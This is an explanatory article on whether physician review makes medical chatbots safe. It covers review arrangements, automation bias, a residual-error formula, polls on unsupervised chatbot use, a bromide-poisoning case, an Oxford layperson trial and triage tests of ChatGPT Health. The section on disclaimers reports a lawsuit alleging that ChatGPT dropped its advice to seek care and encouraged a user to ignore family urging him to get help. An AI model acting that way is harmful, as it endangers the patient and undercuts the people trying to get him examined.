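# When a physician's review makes medical chatbots safe enough to use

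## What a physician's review of chatbot output is meant to do

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. They can take a patient's history, suggest what might be wrong and write a treatment plan. They also make mistakes, which read as fluently as their correct answers. The usual proposed remedy is physician oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets a physician correct an AI output, stop it or examine it afterwards. Medicine has long supervised people this way. A senior doctor co-signs a junior's prescriptions and is responsible for care that a nurse practitioner gives. Whether such supervision also works for chatbots depends on what the physician sees, when she sees it and how well she spots the errors they make.

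### Supplement and substitute

A supplement is an AI tool whose output a clinician should check before it is used to decide a patient's care. For example, a family doctor might have software draft a reply to a message about a rash, then read and correct the draft before sending it. A substitute is a tool whose output patients act on directly, as when a father asks a chatbot whether his daughter's fever can wait until Monday and waits because the answer is yes. The same model may be used in both kinds of tool.

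The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, makes a similar distinction in its January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. It says such software informs a professional's decision and is not intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a medical device.

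You can't tell from a product's label whether doctors use a chatbot as intended, to supplement their own judgment. A doctor who sends forty drafts without reading them is using it as a substitute.

### Where the physician stands

The strictest position is review before release, where the physician reads and approves each output before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a system built this way at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their chatbot interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or individual advice. It then writes a structured case note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees these beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either authorises the message or asks to follow up with the patient directly. Software that advises only the doctor also belongs in this position,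 since the doctor decides whether to act on the advice before it affects the patient.

In live monitoring, the physician watches the chat as it happens and can interrupt it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used this arrangement at a Boston clinic, where a physician followed each chat over a video call with screen sharing. She was to step in if she feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if she saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards she talked with the patient and corrected any errors. Because a physician monitoring live reads each message at about the same time as the patient, she can correct a mistake but usually can't keep the patient from reading it.

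In retrospective review, the physician examines all outputs, or a sample of them, after patients have received them. This is often too late for the first patient harmed by an error, but the physician can find a pattern and stop the tool before the error reaches many more. Sampling makes this slow when errors are rare. If ten of ten thousand outputs are harmful, a physician who reads one in twenty will come across an average of 0.5 harmful outputs.

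A physician may also hear about the chat at a later visit, from the patient or from a transcript. This is the loosest arrangement, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. Brodeur and colleagues sent transcripts and summaries to the treating clinicians before the appointment, but the clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had had no chance to read either. Outside a study, the patient would have to remember to mention the chat.

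In the last arrangement, the clinician works first and the AI checks her work. Prescribing software has done a simple version of this for years by warning of dangerous drug combinations. The clinician still makes the final decision, but it is uncertain whether she will heed the correct warnings and override the false ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence, or one's own knowledge, should lead to rejecting it. It causes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of computer readings of heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a mistaken computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and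 some patients got drugs they did not need. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

### The claims on each side

The case for review is that physicians know things about a patient and her circumstances that were never mentioned in the chat, can examine her, and are personally and professionally accountable for what happens to her.

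There are several objections to relying on physician review. People are bad at watching for rare errors, and the AI's output may draw on more knowledge of the problem than the reviewer has. Physicians also have little time to spare for review, and most of what patients ask chatbots never reaches a reviewer.

All seven claims have yet to be tested against the cases, and they start with uneven support. On context, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the clinician's ability to draw out a patient's social situation and goals as a hypothesis that no direct comparison has established. Physical examination is an advantage only when the physician meets the patient, which a doctor approving drafts at a desk does not do unless she turns the review into a visit. Accountability gives a reviewer a reason to look for errors but does not help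 her see them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that authority and responsibility should stay with the clinician, but warns that automation bias undermines this in practice, above all under time pressure.

The evidence on vigilance is older and firmer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. A clinic using a good chatbot largely fits this description. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software, apparently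 because they had stopped looking for errors themselves.

Physicians who review an AI's output may now know less than the AI does. Sánchez found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial on managing patients, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not necessarily score higher than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. But the diagnostic trial used vignettes, written patient cases that include all the relevant information, so physicians could not benefit from knowing the actual patient.

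Vedadi and colleagues estimate that reviewing their system's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. By that estimate, review still takes well over half as long as a consultation. For urgent decisions, the FDA assumes in its guidance that a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Better reviewing also can't address unsupervised use. Even among the patients Brodeur and colleagues recruited, almost a quarter had already used a chatbot for their own health.

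### When review lowers the error rate

Three quantities decide whether review reduces harm, at least on a simple count. Call e the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that would be harmful if nobody changed them. The catch rate, c, is the share of those harmful errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The harmful edit rate, d, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer makes worse. After review, two groups of harmful outputs remain: the errors she missed, e(1 − c), and the errors she introduced, (1 − e)d. Their sum is the residual error:

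residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Review helps only if this sum is smaller than e, which means that the errors she removes, ec, must outnumber those she adds, (1 − e)d. Solving for e gives the threshold:

e > d / (c + d)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful errors and spoils 1% of sound outputs. These percentages and the error rates in the table are invented.

| AI error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Residual error | Effect of review |
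|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% | helps |
| about 1.6% | 0.66% | 0.98% | about 1.6% | none |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% | hurts |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, and only the AI improves. The same review that removes two fifths of the harm from the weaker system adds harm to the stronger one. As e approaches zero, the residual error approaches d, the rate at which the reviewer introduces errors, and no improvement in the AI can bring it below that.

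Reviewers also introduce errors, at a rate d that is easy to overlook. In Google's test, physicians' edits lowered the diagnostic quality of some case notes. The share of errors a physician catches, c, can also change. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors in drafts and counting how many get fixed, but research on complacency suggests that it will fall as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI errs in 2% of drafts and the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of the good ones. If she catches 60% of the AI's errors, review lowers the overall error rate to 1.78%. If long stretches of good drafts have made her less attentive and she catches only 30%, the rate is 2.38%, which is higher than with no review.

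A recent experiment provides measured values for the formula. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, then let them revise after seeing the answer and citations from an LLM system called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. These results seem to support pairing physicians with the system.

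The published counts also allow a comparison with CORA alone, which made fewer errors than the physicians who used it. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), while the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128 (17.4%). Treated as reviewers, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a harmful edit rate of about 10%. These rates put the threshold near 24%, roughly twice CORA's actual error rate. So although the physicians did better with CORA's help, their review made its answers less accurate overall. A study that reports only the physicians' improvement has not shown that review makes a chatbot safer.

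This result supports only limited conclusions, because the physicians were answering exam questions with no patient in front of them and so lacked most of what the case for review relies on. In most of the 67 cases, they had also been wrong from the start and stuck to their answer. The finding about citations is more likely to apply elsewhere. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases where she judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where she thought one did. These numbers are small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that how often physicians catch a wrong answer depends partly on how well supported it looks.

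The formula is also limited because it counts every error equally, whether it is a missed heart attack or a needless blood test. Suppose that the average error the reviewer catches would do w times as much harm as the average error she introduces. Review then reduces total harm when w × ec is greater than (1 − e)d. For the invented reviewer facing an AI that errs 1% of the time, that happens once w exceeds 1.65. Her review is then worth having even though she introduces more errors than she catches. A reviewer can also have a high catch rate and still leave patients in danger, if she fixes dozens of clumsy sentences that are counted as errors but misses one lethal dose. In the prescribing experiment, most of the errors that participants missed because there was no alert were serious. A hospital therefore learns rather little about patient safety from a catch rate that isn't broken down by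 severity.

### What a run without failures can prove

Several trials of medical AI report no serious failures, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if n cases show no failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n.

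Brodeur and colleagues completed 100 monitored chats without a safety stop. By the rule of three, the share of such chats that would call for a stop could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits over the same months, and 3% of those is about 44 patients. Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 consecutive chats without a stop.

The rule also assumes that the cases resemble those the tool will meet later, and that somebody would have recognised any failure. The second assumption is a problem in a supervised trial, because the person counting the failures is often the reviewer whose catch rate is in doubt. Even if she misses nothing, 100 cases without a failure are too few to show whether her review is worth keeping. With the invented catch and edit rates above, review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.6%.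 It would take some 183 consecutive cases without a harmful output to be reasonably sure that the error rate was that low.

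## Patients who use chatbots without a clinician

When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, no physician sees the question or the answer. Three polls show how common this has become in the US. The nonprofit West Health ran one with the polling company Gallup and reported the results in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, and Pew Research Center (2026) ran the other two. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) adds a worldwide count from the company's own message data.

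| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | 5,660 US adults, October to December 2025 | People who have used AI for information or advice about physical or mental health | 25% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | People who did so in the past year | 32% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | People who use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms | 50% of chatbot users, about 26% of all adults |
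| OpenAI | ChatGPT users worldwide | People who send a prompt about healthcare on a given day | more than 40 million |

The polls asked different questions. Gallup asked whether people had, in the past 30 days, used "an AI tool or chatbot for health-related information or advice" for any of a dozen reasons. Gallup calls those who had "recent users". Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 55% of these users had read the AI summaries that appear above web search results. KFF asked where people had looked for health information or advice over the past year. Pew asked only people who use chatbots whether they "ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following health and medical reasons".

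OpenAI based its daily figure on a count of prompts about healthcare, not on a survey. That category includes insurance claims and hospital bills as well as symptoms, so fewer people than the figure suggests want medical advice on a given day. OpenAI also says that three in five US adults used AI for their health in the past three months, nearly twice the share KFF found for a whole year. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey behind OpenAI's report as one of ChatGPT users, which may explain the gap.

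Among Gallup's recent users, 58% had asked about physical symptoms, 46% about the side effects of medicines and 24% about mental health or emotional concerns. People also use chatbots for triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. Pew found that 29% of chatbot users, or about 15% of all American adults, ask whether they need a doctor at all, and KFF's figure for the past year is 16%. Use is also common in Australia, where InSight+ (2026) reports that 46% of people had recently used an AI tool for health advice.

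### Skipped visits and unsafe advice

In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. The rest include people who had no reason to follow up, such as someone who wanted to know how much protein to eat. Gallup asked more directly about skipped visits and found that 14% of recent users had not seen a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of what the AI told them.

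West Health estimates that the 14% of recent users who skipped a visit represent about 14 million adults, which does not fit its other results. It also estimates that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Recent users are only some of those 66 million, so the number who skipped a visit should be below 9 million.

The polls can't show how many of the skipped visits mattered. Some would have been unnecessary, and 19% of users told Gallup that AI had helped them avoid needless tests or procedures, but this was the patients' own judgment. So was the view of the 11% of recent users who said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out bad advice that users didn't recognise, and may include sound advice that alarmed them. CTV News reports a Canadian survey in which people who followed AI health advice were five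 times more likely to say it had harmed their health than people who didn't. The advice could hardly have harmed people who ignored it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

### The man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but the laboratory measured his chloride at 126 mmol/L, well above the normal upper limit of 108. His sodium was normal.

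Doctors combine such readings into the anion gap, which is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. It is normally positive. His was:

141 − (126 + 36) = −21

A negative gap with normal sodium suggested that the chloride reading was false. The electrode that laboratories commonly use to measure chloride also detects bromide, so a patient with a lot of bromide in his blood appears to have too much chloride. The man's doctors consulted poison control specialists, ruled out other explanations and concluded that he most likely had bromism, or bromide poisoning. A bromide test measured 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

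During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic drug and intravenous fluids. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try cutting out chloride. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

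His doctors never saw the chat, so they could not tell how he had phrased his question, whether he had mentioned food or whether the answer included a warning. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both now long outdated. They thought the answer had probably concerned other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

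Some later accounts go beyond what the case report establishes. Digital Trends, for example, writes that the man "was told to swap table salt for sodium bromide". He may instead have asked a chemistry question, received a correct answer, and wrongly applied it to his diet. To prevent a repeat, a developer would need to know which happened.

The missing chat probably didn't delay his treatment much, since the blood tests had pointed to bromide before he was well enough to mention ChatGPT. Knowing what he had been putting on his food would have helped sooner.

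### Harm that leaves no record

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues begin their argument in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (*Nature Health*, 2026) with the bromide case. They point out that older kinds of medical harm leave a record. A doctor's advice goes into a chart, and a drug's side effects can go into a public reporting system, where someone can notice a pattern across reports that no single clinician could have seen.

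Advice from a chatbot leaves no such record outside the company that runs it. A user who is wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may also never connect that chat with a late diagnosis. So only the company can review past chats for errors, and it has little commercial reason to publish what it finds.

DeVerna and colleagues want patients to have a right to their own health chats so they can show them to a clinician. They want companies to disclose the exchanges they flag internally, and they want malpractice liability to extend to chatbots. They also propose a system that collects and investigates reports of harm, as regulators do for drugs. Independent researchers would get continuing access to data from deployed systems. Platforms would treat health questions as a separate, riskier category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted.

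The right to one's own chats may add less than it seems to, because some patients already have them. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's replies to Scott Winters, who spent weeks in a recliner before he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. One reply described his symptoms as "not something dangerous". In the bromide case, Eichenberger and colleagues say that they had no access to the log, but they don't say whether the patient still had it.

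Vetted sources might not have helped the man who took bromide either. If he asked what can replace chloride, as his doctors later did, a platform might well have treated that as a chemistry question rather than a medical one. A chatbot could still have prevented the harm by asking what the substitute was for.

A reporting system would find some harms that now go unnoticed, but only if a patient or doctor suspected the chatbot. Researchers with access to the chats would not need that suspicion, but they would not know what the patient did next, and doctors do not see the chatbot's advice. Measuring harm would therefore require linking chats to medical records, which raises a serious privacy problem. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that any wider access to health chats would need careful limits. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were already concerned about the privacy of medical information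 that people give to AI tools.

### What users would otherwise have done

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and others reply that a chatbot is often better than patients' alternatives. OpenAI makes a similar case from its own data, saying that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. A clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week and about 60% of most people's waking hours, so questions asked at random times would produce roughly the same figure. Still, most of these users could not have walked into a clinic at that moment, though many could have gone the next day.

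OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Some of those places will still have a family doctor.

Whether Wachter is right depends on what each user would have done without the chatbot. His argument is strongest for people who can't get care. Among Gallup's recent users, 14% turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit and 16% because they couldn't access a provider. Among those in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% turned to AI because they couldn't pay, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

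Many of these people would otherwise have searched the web, looked on social media or waited. In a later KFF poll, a third of uninsured adults who used social media for health information said a major reason they did so was that they had no regular provider or couldn't afford one. For them, a chatbot is an improvement if it is better than a stranger's video and they can get useful advice from it. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that many laypeople struggle to get such advice. A chatbot may also be the only adviser that some people will consult. In Gallup's survey, 18% of recent users said they turned to one partly because they were embarrassed to talk to a person.

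The argument is weaker for the 27% who didn't want to pay for a visit and the 21% who didn't have time to make an appointment. Without a chatbot, some of them would have seen a clinician, as would the 14% who skipped a visit because of the AI's answers. For these people the chatbot replaced a clinician, so it has to be nearly as good as one at recognising who needs care.

If patients in an emergency all follow a chatbot's advice, it helps them as a group only when it sends more of them to emergency care than would have gone on their own. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 vignettes, each in 16 variants. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and directed the other 48% to urgent enough care.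 With everyone following its advice, the tool would help uninsured patients if only a third of them would have gone to hospital on their own, but would harm insured patients if two thirds would have gone.

The real harms and benefits are both likely to be smaller, because some patients will ignore false reassurance and others can't afford to follow good advice. Patients may also describe an emergency less clearly than a clinician writing a vignette. But the calculation shows why one accuracy figure can't settle the argument for all users.

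Most users also see a doctor, and for them the chatbot often replaces a web search before or after the visit. Among recent users surveyed by Gallup, 59% had used AI to research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. The visit gives the doctor a chance to correct the chatbot's mistakes, but the chatbot can also influence the doctor.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of them used it. The chatbot's answers usually included warnings about medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Access lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share including tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

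These changes appeared mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. They may have been improvements, since overuse of some of the medicines is well documented and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term. Even so, the chatbot's advice has already affected what such a patient asks the doctor for, so the doctor is not an independent check on it.

### Why "consult your doctor" is not oversight

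Chatbots often tell users to see a professional. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models required such disclaimers on medical matters and listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. When Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* covered the bromide case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

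A disclaimer telling patients to consult a professional is not physician oversight, because it does not send the chatbot's answer to a physician. Patients must decide whether the answer needs checking, and they have the least reason to check when the chatbot has just told them that nothing is wrong. The disclaimer is particularly weak for people who asked the chatbot whether to see a doctor. If the chatbot says both that their symptoms are harmless and that they should consult a professional, they can easily treat the second part as a formality.

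A chatbot may also stop telling a patient to see a physician. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT first gave him this advice but dropped it in later conversations, suggested specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. If his claims are accurate, his friends and family did more than the disclaimer to get him examined.

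### When the clinician finds out

A clinician who asks a patient about AI use can review the advice he received and stop him from continuing to follow it, though she can't undo what he has already done. If clinicians had asked early on whether the man who ate bromide had recently changed his diet, and where he got the idea, they might have learned about the sodium bromide sooner, although he was paranoid and may not have answered. Eichenberger and colleagues advise clinicians to consider AI when they ask where patients get their health information.

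A physician can learn more from the transcript of a patient's chatbot conversation than from his memory of it. The transcript shows how he described his symptoms, what he left out and whether he overlooked a warning. If he never told the chatbot that he takes a blood thinner, she can see that its advice on painkillers didn't account for the drug. But the transcript may also contain a confident diagnosis, which exposes her to automation bias. She can reduce that risk by taking the patient's history herself before she reads it.

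Reading takes time, and the clinicians in the Boston trial did not always get to do it. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* cites a survey by the appointment-booking company Zocdoc in which 83% of clinicians said they had needed to correct AI errors, and 63% said this added time to appointments. In the Chinese trial, doctors found that patients with chatbot access described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, but thought these patients followed their advice less.

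Many patients don't tell their clinician that they used a chatbot. West Health and KFF report how many users saw a clinician, but not how many told the clinician about the AI. In the Zocdoc survey, 23% of patients said they had hidden their AI use and another 24% said they would, most often to avoid feeling judged. Zocdoc has a commercial interest in doctor visits, so these numbers need confirmation from a more neutral source. Still, they suggest that clinicians should ask about AI use without sounding accusatory. Even a clinician who asks every patient will miss people who skipped a visit on a chatbot's advice, unless they come in later for something else.

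## An Oxford experiment on laypeople who asked chatbots for medical help

A chatbot with good medical knowledge can still fail to help if users don't describe their symptoms well enough for it to identify the problem, or don't understand its answer or act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested all of these steps together in a randomised trial run from Oxford (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

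The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online research platform between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios and said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

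Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then wrote a differential diagnosis for each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists. Participants had to match the first group's choice exactly, but they only had to name one condition from the merged list, even if the others they named were wrong.

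When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users and did better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of controls did. On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for choosing a service, where the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

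The choice of service matters more for safety than the diagnosis, because a patient who goes to an emergency department with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor who can correct it, while one who stays at home may not. The models also did worse on this measure. Even if every participant had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, over 40% would have chosen the wrong service.

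### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the chats for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

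On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when a participant relayed the scenario than when they received it directly. The rate fell by at least another 34 points after the chat, because participants left out of their answers relevant conditions that the model had mentioned.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

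The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same chat, the Australian emergency number.

Even a good reply usually mixed right and wrong suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

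Two common ways of testing medical chatbots failed to predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. The researchers also had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of chats, far more often than real people did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. A developer can't learn from either test whether the public will be able to use a chatbot.

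### Two people with the same headache

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants asked GPT-4o about this case. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

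The missing word explains part of the difference, because sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. But the advice to lie down was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too and was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

A physician talking to the same patient would have asked how quickly the pain came on, as she would with any severe headache, because patients can't be expected to know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes this work as closing a "preformulation gap" between what a patient first says and a question that medicine can answer. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A physician can also test whether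 the patient's neck is really stiff and ask, before he leaves, what he plans to do next. Developers can build chatbots that take a history too, as Google has done, but the Oxford participants mostly had to decide for themselves what to mention.

Suppose a physician reviews GPT-4o's replies but not the messages that prompted them. Advice to rest in a dark room is sensible for a migraine, and she can't tell from the reply that this patient has a stiff neck. However careful she is, she will catch almost no errors of this kind. If she reads the whole chat, she can see that the patient has a stiff neck and that nobody asked about onset.

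A physician who reads the transcript still can't tell how the patient understood the answer. Most of the loss in accuracy in the Oxford trial came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, and a reviewer would have had no reason to correct many of those chats. The physician has to speak to the patient to find out whether he has understood good advice.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

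The Oxford participants used general-purpose models from 2024. OpenAI launched a newer tool, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The study used 60 vignettes and no lay participants. The vignettes covered 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, added or left out an obstacle to getting care, and added or left out an "anchoring" remark that might sway the assessment. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first.

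To set the reference standard, three physicians independently assigned each vignette a level using clinical guidelines, then settled their differences. Their initial ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the table covers only those. For the rest, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
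|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent ones. Many of its mistakes erred on the side of the individual patient's safety. When people who could safely have stayed at home gave only their symptoms and history, it told 95% of them to see a doctor.

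The 52% comes from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 were about asthma. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, his blood showed early signs that his breathing was failing. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 32 responses, all to the version with laboratory results. In several of these, it named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

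At a peer reviewer's prompting, the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. That is plausible, but four scenarios of the first kind and two of the second are thin evidence. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the study had not really run 960 separate tests. For the same reason, the 128 correct responses are closer to four observations than to 128, too few to set a useful upper limit on the failure rate.

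In vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 3.3% of responses without the anchoring remark and 13.3% with it. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out.

The team also checked when the tool displayed its crisis message for people thinking of suicide. For a patient who had already identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but in none that added laboratory results and vital signs. Because unrelated test results can suppress the message, someone needs to check for conversations where it should have appeared but didn't. A reviewer who reads only the conversations that the tool flags would miss them.

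### How much the test format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then tested how much of the under-triage came from the way the Mount Sinai researchers had put the questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they gave the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Mount Sinai's exact prompt, the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When they kept the patient wording but required a single-letter answer, it was 21%.

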